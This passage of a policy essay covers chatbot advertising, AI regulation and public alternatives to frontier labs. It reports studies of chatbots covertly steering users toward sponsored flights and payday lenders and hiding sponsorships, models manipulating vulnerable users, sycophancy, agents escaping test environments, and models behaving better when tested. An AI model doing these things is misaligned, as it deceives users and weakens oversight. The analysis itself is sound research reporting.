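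Labels helped little. Participants in the fourth group knew from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, and could see which ones, but more than half still chose a sponsored book. The difference from the unlabelled group was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't realise they should also doubt the chatbot's arguments. Telling the chatbot to be discreet weakened its influence but made that influence much harder to detect.

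The models praised nearly all the sponsored books, but whether people chose one correlated more with how the models described the other books. They added warnings to those books or gave them short, flat descriptions. The models rarely made outright false claims, so a rule against lying would have stopped very little of this. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so this part of the study can't prove that the tactics caused people's choices.

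It is less clear how much participants lost. At the end, they could swap their book for $1. Between 30 and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant difference between groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbot had genuinely convinced people. After the researchers revealed what they had done, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and barely changed in the search group.

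But about two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost $7.40 on average. Most of them evidently didn't care much which book they got, so their choices were easy to change. The sponsored books were also picked at random from readers' lists of the best of the decade, so they were usually about as good as the rest. The experiment shows that a chatbot can change a lot of low-stakes choices without people noticing, but not that people would accept a bad mortgage as readily. Unlike the researchers, though, a real advertiser could match products to people and try again in later conversations.

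### Models that favour the sponsor

In the book experiment, the researchers told the models to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, studied what models do when the instruction leaves them some choice. They asked 23 models, acting as assistants on a flight-booking site, to prioritise certain airlines, but did not make this a firm rule. A user then wanted help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

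Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. A rich traveller may mind the cost less but still gains nothing from paying double for an equivalent flight.

The models did worse in some other tests. When a user asked to book with a particular airline, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. Models that did this often didn't mention the sponsorship, with GPT-5.1 leaving it out 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98%. Claude had been one of the better models at resisting the expensive flight, so a model can handle one conflict of interest well and another badly. GPT-5.1 also recommended a predatory lender in 71% of cases where a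 user's question made one relevant. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding a sponsorship could break American rules on deceptive advertising.

In *Just Ask for a Table* (May 2026), Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the expensive flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the OpenAI models 53%. When the user also briefly asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate fell to 1% for the open-weight models and zero for the OpenAI models.

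This defence takes remarkably little effort, but people have to suspect a problem before they use it, and most of the book buyers suspected nothing. It is also designed for comparing products, which not every user needs to do. When a user described being in financial distress, the OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials and the open-weight models did so in 958 out of 1,000. A table of payday loans might help that person find the cheapest one, but the best advice may be not to take one. Maier and colleagues think that neither better-informed users nor price-comparison sites would solve this problem, which leaves it to developers to train their models not to promote such products.

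The general pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages. Maier and colleagues found that small choices in how they ran the tests could change a result by tens of percentage points. They also measured a rate of 45% for GPT-4o, while the original study implied about 71%, possibly because OpenAI had updated the model between the two studies.

All three studies put the promotion inside the chatbot's answer, which OpenAI says it does not do. They show what happens if a company has a model promote a sponsor, but they are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers.

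However, OpenAI is already testing something closer to these experiments. In September, its *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced Sponsored Agents, which let a user click on an ad and talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. This differs from secret steering because the user has chosen to talk to a business. But Salvi and colleagues found that people who know a chatbot is promoting something are still easy to persuade. OpenAI could limit what these agents may do, for example by forbidding them to disparage rival products, and let outsiders test whether they comply.

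### Flattery and time spent

A company can also steer its users by making its chatbot so agreeable that they keep coming back. OpenAI has promised not to do this for the sake of advertising. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) includes the principle "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

There is little public evidence on whether ads have changed how any lab trains its models, but there is good evidence that flattery can get into a model without them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that limited flattery. The New York Times later reported that in tests before the release, users had been more likely to return daily to the flattering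 version.

A 2024 laboratory experiment suggests that this steering could get much worse. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get good ratings from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users who were easily influenced, even when only 2% were vulnerable, and behaved normally with the rest. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the problem.

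Nine months before it announced ads, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model flatter users, so getting rid of ads wouldn't get rid of flattery. Subscription companies also want their customers to come back. But advertising makes longer conversations more profitable, while a subscription company earns nothing extra when a subscriber talks for three hours instead of one, and has to pay for the additional computing.

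### Hitzig's resignation

The economist Zoë Hitzig spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI, where she helped shape how it built and priced its models. She resigned on 9 February, the day the ads launched, and explained why in an essay for the New York Times, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*.

Hitzig doesn't think ads are wrong in themselves. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she accepts that AI is expensive to run and that ads can help pay for it. Her concern is that people have confided medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs to ChatGPT, partly because they thought it had no agenda. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*, she calls the result "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". Advertising based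 on this archive could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet understands well or knows how to prevent.

She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later ones, because a company that depends on advertising has a growing reason to override its own rules. Her example is Facebook, which in its early years promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, and later abandoned those promises.

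In 1998 Google's founders wrote that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers", but they started selling ads two years later. In 2024 Sam Altman called ads a "last resort" (Tangermann, *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust*). In *First Look at OpenAI Ads*, Battelle (2026) found the first ads in ChatGPT fairly harmless and thought they followed the same pattern as early ads on Google and Facebook. He also noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and "new ways for businesses to interact with consumers".

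OpenAI has used that freedom. Its first ads were links below an answer, and it charged advertisers by the view. By October it had added ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, campaigns that aim for purchases or other outcomes, and Sponsored Agents. Its main promises are still that ads don't influence answers, that it labels ads, and that advertisers can't read conversations.

OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent has become less prominent. It was in the January principles, but the February launch post restated them without it and left it out of a closing list of what "will always remain true". OpenAI hasn't withdrawn the promise, and the omission may mean nothing. But this promise conflicts with how advertising makes money more directly than the others do, so the company should repeat it and publish figures that would show whether it is keeping it.

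Hitzig's fear of gradual erosion therefore has some support, though less than a year of evidence is not enough to settle the question. OpenAI seems to have expanded its advertising mostly without breaking its promises.

### Her alternatives

Hitzig proposes three ways to pay for free access or make advertising safer. One is a cross-subsidy, in which businesses that use AI to do large amounts of work once done by employees would pay a surcharge to fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a similar fund, which helps connect poor and rural households. But a lab that added a surcharge alone would lose business customers to its rivals, so this would probably need a law or an agreement among the labs.

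Another option is to allow ads but give an independent body binding power over how the company uses personal data. This would fix the main weakness of OpenAI's principles, which is that OpenAI can rewrite them. The body would need access to the ad system and the power to stop a new use of data before it begins. Otherwise it would depend on the company's permission, like the evaluators who work inside labs.

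Her third idea is to put users' data under the control of a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act for them. She points to MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative that holds its members' health records in encrypted form and lets each member accept or refuse any request from researchers. Members vote on its policies and elect an ethics board that reviews requests. This works for occasional research requests, but few people would want to approve every use of their conversations in ad auctions, so a cooperative for chatbot users would have to set general rules for them. It would also govern only the data, so a company could still train its chatbot to praise a sponsor without knowing anything about its users.

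### Free with ads, or paid without

OpenAI argues that ads let people use AI who couldn't otherwise afford it. Running a chatbot for a billion people is expensive. If subscriptions had to cover the whole cost, the company would probably reduce what free users get, which would most hurt people for whom $8 a month is a lot of money. Altman made this argument against Anthropic in February, saying it sold an expensive product to rich people.

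This argument is serious because letting only people with money use good AI also concentrates advantage, and ads are a proven way to make something free. Hitzig agrees that unequal access matters. The two outcomes she fears most are a technology that manipulates the people who use it for free and one that benefits only the few who can pay.

But the people who gain from free access also bear most of the risk. Plus subscribers see no ads, while people who can only afford Go pay and still see them. Exposure to ads may also vary among free users. Using 91 simulated accounts, Emma Lurie and colleagues found that ChatGPT was more likely to show ads to lower-income users, as Communicate reports in *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Simulated accounts can't show how ads affect real people, but if this pattern is real, poorer users face more commercial pressure even when they use the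 same product.

The argument for access supports having some ads, but not every kind. A company could choose ads using only the current conversation, keep them out of the chatbot's own words, and refuse products such as payday loans that harm the people most likely to click on them. These limits would reduce its revenue per user, and OpenAI could say by how much. Without that figure, it is hard to tell how much of the advertising pays for access and how much pays for other things, such as training the next model.

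### How much advertising adds to the labs' power

Most of the harm described here is harm to consumers. If millions of travellers overpay for flights, the total loss is large, but these losses don't give a lab power to make decisions that others can't refuse or reverse. Users can switch to another chatbot, pay for one without ads or ask for a comparison table. Consumer protection agencies have dealt with misleading advertising for a century, and many of their rules already apply to chatbots.

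Advertising adds to concentrated power in some ways, most importantly through the money it brings in. OpenAI's ads pay for a tiny part of its computing, but Google and Meta, which get most of their revenue from advertising, plan to spend about $340 billion between them on capital investment this year. Ads on search pages and social media have made these two companies rich enough to compete at the frontier, whether or not they ever put an ad in a chatbot.

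Advertising also gives a company the ability to influence people without their knowledge, which leaves them no chance to refuse. A company that has built detailed profiles of a billion people, and measured which messages make them act, could use the same tools to change how they vote or what they think of a proposed law. Salvi and colleagues warn that political campaigns could exploit the kind of hidden persuasion they tested. No lab is known to have done this, and people may be harder to persuade about politics than about ebooks. But a company that already had the tools could do it much more easily than one that had to build them in secret.

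Without ads, labs would have one less reason to build those tools, but they would keep most of their power. Anthropic shows no ads in Claude, yet it has internal models far more capable than its public ones, and its chief executive has said that AI companies are among those that might use AI to seize power. A lab with no advertisers can still train its chatbot to promote the lab's own interests, and it has one less reason than OpenAI to tell users when an answer serves someone other than them.

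## Laws that would put private development under public oversight

A lab can't rewrite the law the way it can rewrite its own policies on safety or advertising. By December 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the European Union had all passed laws on frontier AI. These laws mainly require labs to describe their safety work and report what goes wrong. Neither California nor New York requires a lab to get anyone's approval before it trains or releases a model.

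### What labs already have to disclose

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model it releases. It must also tell the state's Office of Emergency Services how it has assessed the risk of a catastrophe from its internal use of a model. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.

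New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois has passed a law of the same kind. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A voluntary code of practice explains how labs can comply.

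The table compares the three most important laws. The entries on internal use and reporting to officials draw on Kwon and Casper's *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

| Law | What the public sees | What officials receive | Internal use | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework, report on each released model | Summary of risks from internal use every quarter, incidents within 15 days | Covered | $1 million per violation |
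| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours, registration as a developer | Covered | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and its code | Summary of the training data | Safety framework, detailed report when a model goes on the market, serious incidents | Partly covered | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

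The American fines are tiny for the labs. One of OpenAI's heaviest users can use $1 million worth of agents in about six weeks. The European maximum is a serious threat, since 3% of Google's turnover is around $12 billion.

SB 53 also lets a lab decide what goes in its safety framework and change it later, as long as the lab publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. So in February the law didn't prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to stop training.

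### How internal use escapes

All three laws address internal use, but Kwon and Casper found that a lot of it could still fall outside them. Some duties in California and New York depend on whether a lab uses a model "extensively", a word neither law defines. The EU's rules cover a system that a company puts into service for its own use, but not one that it builds and uses solely for scientific research. That exemption is narrow as written, but a lab whose unreleased model writes code, generates training data and designs experiments might argue that all of this is research.

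The laws are also written as if a model stays the same between reports. Customers want warning before a product changes, but a lab can retrain an internal model or connect it to new systems every week. Neither state specifies which changes require a new disclosure before the next quarterly summary. In Europe the lab decides whether a change is big enough to matter. If capability doubles every four months, as Pistillo and colleagues estimate, a lab's best model could be 1.7 times as capable by the time the next summary is due.

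The states also have no way to check what they receive, because labs send a summary of their risk assessments without the test results behind it, and neither law provides for independent verification. Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a lab should say about its internal models. A lab could comply with a page saying it had assessed its internal use and considered the risk low. Officials who wanted to know more would have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work at the plant and can see its monitoring data in real time. California does at least protect certain employees who report dangers, which the RAISE Act doesn't.

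Lawmakers easily overlook companies' internal use of AI models, even when they worry about the right dangers. Under a 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, evaluators would have looked for scheming and loss of control, and officials could have demanded a model's code and weights. But the bill penalised companies only for releasing a model, so a lab that used a scheming model only internally would have faced no penalty.

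### The Commission and the research exemption

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly before the end of the month. The investigations could test how far the Commission's powers extend. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. According to Euronews, the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contain and test their models.

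Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to such tests. The Act exempts models built solely for research, as well as research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model on the market. OpenAI's models were unreleased and still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face.

The Commission can reasonably answer that this exclusion doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's servers are part of the real world. But the Act's drafters were thinking of companies that deliberately test a product outside the laboratory, and OpenAI's models got out by accident. Under the code of practice, labs should also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, though a duty to report provides much weaker oversight than a power to inspect.

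If the lawyers are right, the Act covers a chatbot on sale in Paris but not a more capable model that its developer lost control of before release. The Commission couldn't change that alone, because the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree to amend the Act.

### The White House's unpublished rules

The American government reviews some models before release under rules that it hasn't published. They come from an order that President Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets out the process:

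1. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order describes all of this as voluntary and says that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system anyway without an existing or new act of Congress authorising it.

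The administration has nonetheless come close to one. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them for a time. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got permission for a broad launch on 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but argues that no lab could regard the programme as voluntary after seeing that action. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, made a similar criticism in June, calling the programme an involuntary system of preapproval.

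Officials finished the detailed framework by 1 August. Three days later they showed it to more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). The national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries shared responsibility for it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered or even who had access to it.

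More than 25 organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that smaller developers mostly weren't invited to the preview, and that the coalition argues secrecy entrenches the big labs. A company that has read the rules can plan its tests and launch date around them, while a newcomer may learn about a requirement only when an official tells it to delay a launch.

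This objection is strongest for small companies with closed models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open-weight models are exempt, so for now their developers have less to comply with than OpenAI does. But those developers can't read the exemption, which makes it risky to build a business on it. The exemption is also odd on safety grounds, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded.

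There are good reasons to classify the benchmark. Its questions might help attackers, and developers could train their models to do badly on it. Neither reason justifies hiding the deadlines, the name of the official who decides, or how a company can appeal.

### Bills that would let the government block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that were before Congress in early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. FRONTIER is the least prescriptive, while MONITOR goes furthest by requiring approval before any release, which would put the White House's current practice into law.

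None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. That is a big change from September, when Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would have overridden state AI laws while imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). According to Yicai, OpenAI wants one federal standard in place of state laws, while Anthropic opposes overriding them unless the federal law is at least as strong. Nothing is likely to pass soon. This Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills.

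### Kokotajlo's plan to let outsiders look

Daniel Kokotajlo's proposals are meant to make it impossible to build AGI in secret. In an essay published by AI Futures Project, he suggests that a lab whose models reach certain benchmark scores should publish its internal models' best results on every ability of interest. The lab should also publish a safety case, keep it up to date and accept public comments on it. Employees could criticise the safety case publicly without asking the company first. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to every model the lab still uses internally.

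He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the search for flaws. He admits that the same few people would still make the decisions, but they would have to make them while informed outsiders watched. A small group would also find it harder to seize power with AI that everyone knew about.

If a legal duty starts at a certain benchmark score, a lab could evade it by not running the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest running the benchmarks at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They also warn that models may soon reach the top scores on the most useful tests, which would then reveal little. Safety cases are easier to weaken, because a lab can redact the important parts or write too vaguely to be proved wrong. A regulator would therefore need to see the full version and compare it with the public one.

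Even if only one person in 10,000 would misuse access, giving it to ten thousand researchers has about a 63% chance of letting in at least one such person. The damage would be far smaller than from publishing the weights, because the lab could monitor these users and cut them off. But a lab worried about misuse might add extra safeguards to the researchers' version, so they would be studying a different model from the one its staff use. The law would have to require access to the same model, perhaps on the lab's premises for the most dangerous abilities.

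### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wants to regulate frontier AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. A qualified third party, either a public agency or a private organisation licensed by the government, would have to test any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

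The computing threshold is easy to measure but easy to get round. A lab can train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, or give a modest model much more computing time for each problem, and get dangerous abilities from a model below the threshold. A regulator would therefore need the power to call in any model that performed unusually well. Changing the threshold would not solve the harder problem of models that detect a test and behave better during it.

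The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Private AI evaluators who compete for the labs' business would have a similar reason to be lenient. Having the regulator assign an evaluator to each model would remove most of that incentive.

A bigger gap in the June plan was that a lab could avoid a ban on deployment by using the model only internally. Amodei addressed this in November with five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. A lab would have to assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The government could block internal training and use as well as commercial releases, if it followed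 a clear administrative process.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at AI Futures Project, supports the assessments, the testing and the evaluators. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), he also accepts the power to block, though he expects "many huge problems" with it. He disagrees mainly about pacing. Amodei would block models that pass certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety, but nobody can yet measure safety well enough to tell whether a model meets that standard. Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research. A cap could still slow a safe project needlessly, but inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety case.

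### Waiting before building the successor

Amodei's speed limit would require a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic's own version lasts 14 days.

The delay this causes is shorter than the wait, because the lab can keep working with its previous model. Suppose the old model makes research go twice as fast as it would without AI, and the new one three times as fast. During a 75-day wait, the lab does 150 days' worth of research instead of 225. It then needs 25 days with the new model to make up the difference, so the wait delays it by 25 days. In general, a wait of *w* days delays the lab by *w*(1 − *s*/*S*) days, where *s* is the speed with the old model and *S* the speed with the new one. At the same speeds, a 14-day wait would delay the lab by just under five days.

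These delays add up over several models. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If a lab kept to Anthropic's 14 days, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the middle values of wide distributions, and he generously assumes that the rule applies to every small improvement.

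He estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run has a much smaller effect, postponing dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates this. Research continues during the delay, which happens once, whereas the waiting period would apply to each new model.

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that after six more generations of Claude, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months. The longer delay is far more than Lifland expects, mainly because Häggström assumes, in Anthropic's favour, that nothing improves during a wait. Both Häggström and Lifland conclude that the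 wait should be longer.

A lab could also avoid much of the wait without lying. Anthropic's 14 days begin when training ends, but its staff used Mythos widely during the later stages of its development, which the rule, read literally, wouldn't cover. A lab could also delay declaring that training was over, make a series of small improvements that each fell short of making a model "significantly" better, or label research as safety work even though it also improves a model's abilities.

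It would be better to start the waiting period when anyone first uses a version of the model for research, and to measure improvement against the last model that completed its wait. Labs would also have to log which models they use to change training code, and let embedded evaluators read the logs.

### Ninety days in public

Patel would add to the waiting period a requirement that a model be publicly available for at least 90 days before it could help build its successor. This would give outsiders three months to find the model's flaws and decide whether they wanted a more capable one, whereas under Amodei's rule they might never see it. The lab could take as long as it liked to prepare a release, but its new model could not do frontier research in the meantime. If the government also took its full 30 days to review the model, the lab would wait about four months.

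A lab could most easily evade this rule by releasing a model in name only. It could charge an absurd price, allow each customer three questions a day, or publish a version that refused far more than safety required. The law would therefore have to set a minimum number of users and a maximum price relative to the cost of running the model, and define when two models are the same. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for research only if Fable had been out in public. A regulator would have to check that the restricted model and its public counterpart were equally capable.

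The rule also creates a bad incentive, because the 90 days begin at release. A lab in a hurry would want to release the model early, perhaps before its safeguards were ready. Mandatory testing before release would reduce this danger, so Patel's rule works better with Amodei's June plan than by itself. But the combination would make the testing agency very powerful, because by blocking a model's release, it would also stop the lab from using the model for research.

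### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Rather than wait for legislation, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

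Unlike every proposal above, a lawsuit allows a single judge to act without waiting for Congress or the president. If the case gets far enough, the nonprofits could also demand internal documents that no disclosure law covers.

They will probably find it hard to win. Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they have lost money or property, but the danger they describe lies mostly in the future. California courts also sometimes decline such cases when the remedy would involve them in complicated economic policy. Halting frontier AI would do so, because a judge would have to decide which models counted and when work could resume.

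Using the leaders' warnings against them could also backfire, because a company that expects a court to treat such warnings as a confession will have its lawyers remove them. Still, it is fair to ask executives who say their product might kill everyone to explain under oath what they are doing about it.

### Regulatory capture and expertise

Critics of regulation often suspect that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted in June that Amodei would face new accusations of locking in Anthropic's dominance. Thresholds for revenue and computing power weaken this objection, because they exempt most small companies. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier might even help the leader's rivals, because they could catch up while the leader waited.

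Capture can also make the rules weaker. A company with good lobbyists might support a mild federal law that replaced several strict state ones, and present this as accepting regulation. Legislators can help prevent both kinds of capture by publishing drafts and hearing from people with no financial stake, which didn't happen with the White House framework.

Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, but officials have already shown some skill with AI. Charnock and colleagues describe how British and American government testers examined unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI and found universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, which the companies then fixed. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the classified benchmark gives the government a way to tell when a model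 has become dangerous, which a mandatory system would need.

Hacking is easier to test for than loss of control, though, and governments will struggle to hire enough people because they can't come close to matching the labs' salaries. Officials will sometimes make the wrong decision. Lifland replies that letting the government decide is still better than trusting companies to weigh the public risks and benefits of their own work.

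### Delay and China

Oversight can come too late or take too long. Amodei worries about the first problem because AI can change beyond recognition in the years Congress may need to pass a law. He also writes that drug regulators in America and Europe typically take seven or eight years to get a drug through their process, which would be far too long for a model that is out of date within months. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch in 12 days, so a review doesn't have to be slow. A law could set a deadline and let a model go ahead if the agency missed it, except where early tests had found a specific danger.

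Competition with China is a stronger objection to proposals that would delay a lab for longer. Publishing a safety case would reduce a lab's lead only slightly. With a 60-to-90-day waiting period, a lab would lose a couple of months of research by Lifland's estimate. That loss matters if a Chinese lab is close behind. A long pause could eliminate the lead.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so no American law would be enough without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China America was serious, then try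 hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume research as slowly as America could without losing.

The main disagreement is about how hard the safety problem is. The United States might be able to take another year alone if that much careful work would be enough to solve it. But if the work would take ten years, the country would gain little by building an unsafe system before China does.

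### A government that abuses its access

An official who can see models early and block their release can also misuse that power, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this worry hard to dismiss. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while refusing the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's that his family had invested in, or demand political changes to a model's answers as a condition of approval.

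Limits on the power would help. Amodei wants it to cover only his four areas of risk, with protections against political favouritism. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to be temporary and public. It also wants a court to be able to review the restriction, and perhaps Congress to be able to override it. Some evidence about hacking or weapons would have to stay secret, but a judge can read classified material. Putting testers in an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss would also help, though the Supreme Court has been making such agencies harder to create.

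The president already has some power over models, though someone who trusts neither the labs nor the president might prefer that the government have none. The Commerce Department took Mythos and Fable away from the public without any new law, and the White House wrote its review rules afterwards without publishing them. If Congress does nothing, the president will keep that power, and the labs will keep the power to decide for themselves what they build in private.

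## Public, shared and open development as alternatives

Even under the strictest of these laws, the same few companies would still build frontier AI. Other proposals would change who builds it or who has the resulting models. A government could fund its own models, several countries could run a laboratory together, or developers could publish their models' weights.

| Approach | Who pays | Who decides | Who gets access | New concentration it could create |
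| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National public lab | Taxpayers | A government or public research body | Whoever the government chooses, possibly everyone | A state with the best AI as well as police and an army |
| Joint international lab | Member states | A council of members | Member states and their scientists | A single lab with no rival, if members ban other projects |
| Partnership led by the US | The US, its allies, companies and investors | Mainly the US government | Governments and licensed companies in member countries | One frontier project in place of several |
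| Open research commons | Donors, governments and companies | Funders and their committees | Researchers the funders select | A few funders who choose what gets studied |
| Open-weight release | The developer | The developer, then every user | Anyone with enough chips | Dependence on the few companies that can afford to give models away |

Public, shared and open development each give power to somebody new, so it matters whether the new holders would be easier to refuse or replace than the labs.

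### What public money buys so far

Switzerland has one of the most complete public models. In September 2025 two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they trained on a public supercomputer. Along with the weights, they published the code and the means to reconstruct the training data, which few developers do. Outsiders can therefore check for problems they can't check for at OpenAI, such as training data that favours a sponsor.

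Apertus is far from the frontier. Its larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. Training takes roughly six calculations per weight per token, for a total of 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a sixteenth of the amount at which California's SB 53 begins to apply.

Other public projects mostly pay for computing, or for models of a similar kind.

| Project | Money announced | What it pays for |
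| --- | --- | --- |
| Swiss AI Initiative, which built Apertus | About 20 million francs over four years, plus supercomputer time | Open models and research |
| Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure, United States | $75 million from the National Science Foundation, $77 million from Nvidia | Open models for scientists, built by the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225 million | A supercomputer for researchers |
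| AI gigafactories, European Union | A planned fund of €20 billion | Up to five data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each |

The Swiss grant is about as much as Amazon plans to invest every hour this year. The European plan is far larger, but it would provide chips without committing anyone to train a public frontier model. California's SB 53 set up a consortium to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but left legislators to fund it later.

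Small public models are still useful. A city that runs its translation service on Apertus doesn't have to worry that a supplier will raise the price or cut it off. Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* argues for open models and for sharing computing, data and expertise across borders, so that a few companies or countries don't hold all the knowledge. But a government can't use a model this far behind to learn what the labs' best systems can do, and having one doesn't reduce the labs' lead.

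### A laboratory run by many countries

People who want a joint AI laboratory usually have in mind something like CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Its member states contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A frontier AI lab could hardly copy either rule, because armies want the same models that scientists do, and some results would help people build weapons.

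Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a more drastic version in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a ban on everyone else. This would end the race between labs, but it would also concentrate control more than any other proposal here and leave no other lab to notice if the consortium's safety team made a mistake.

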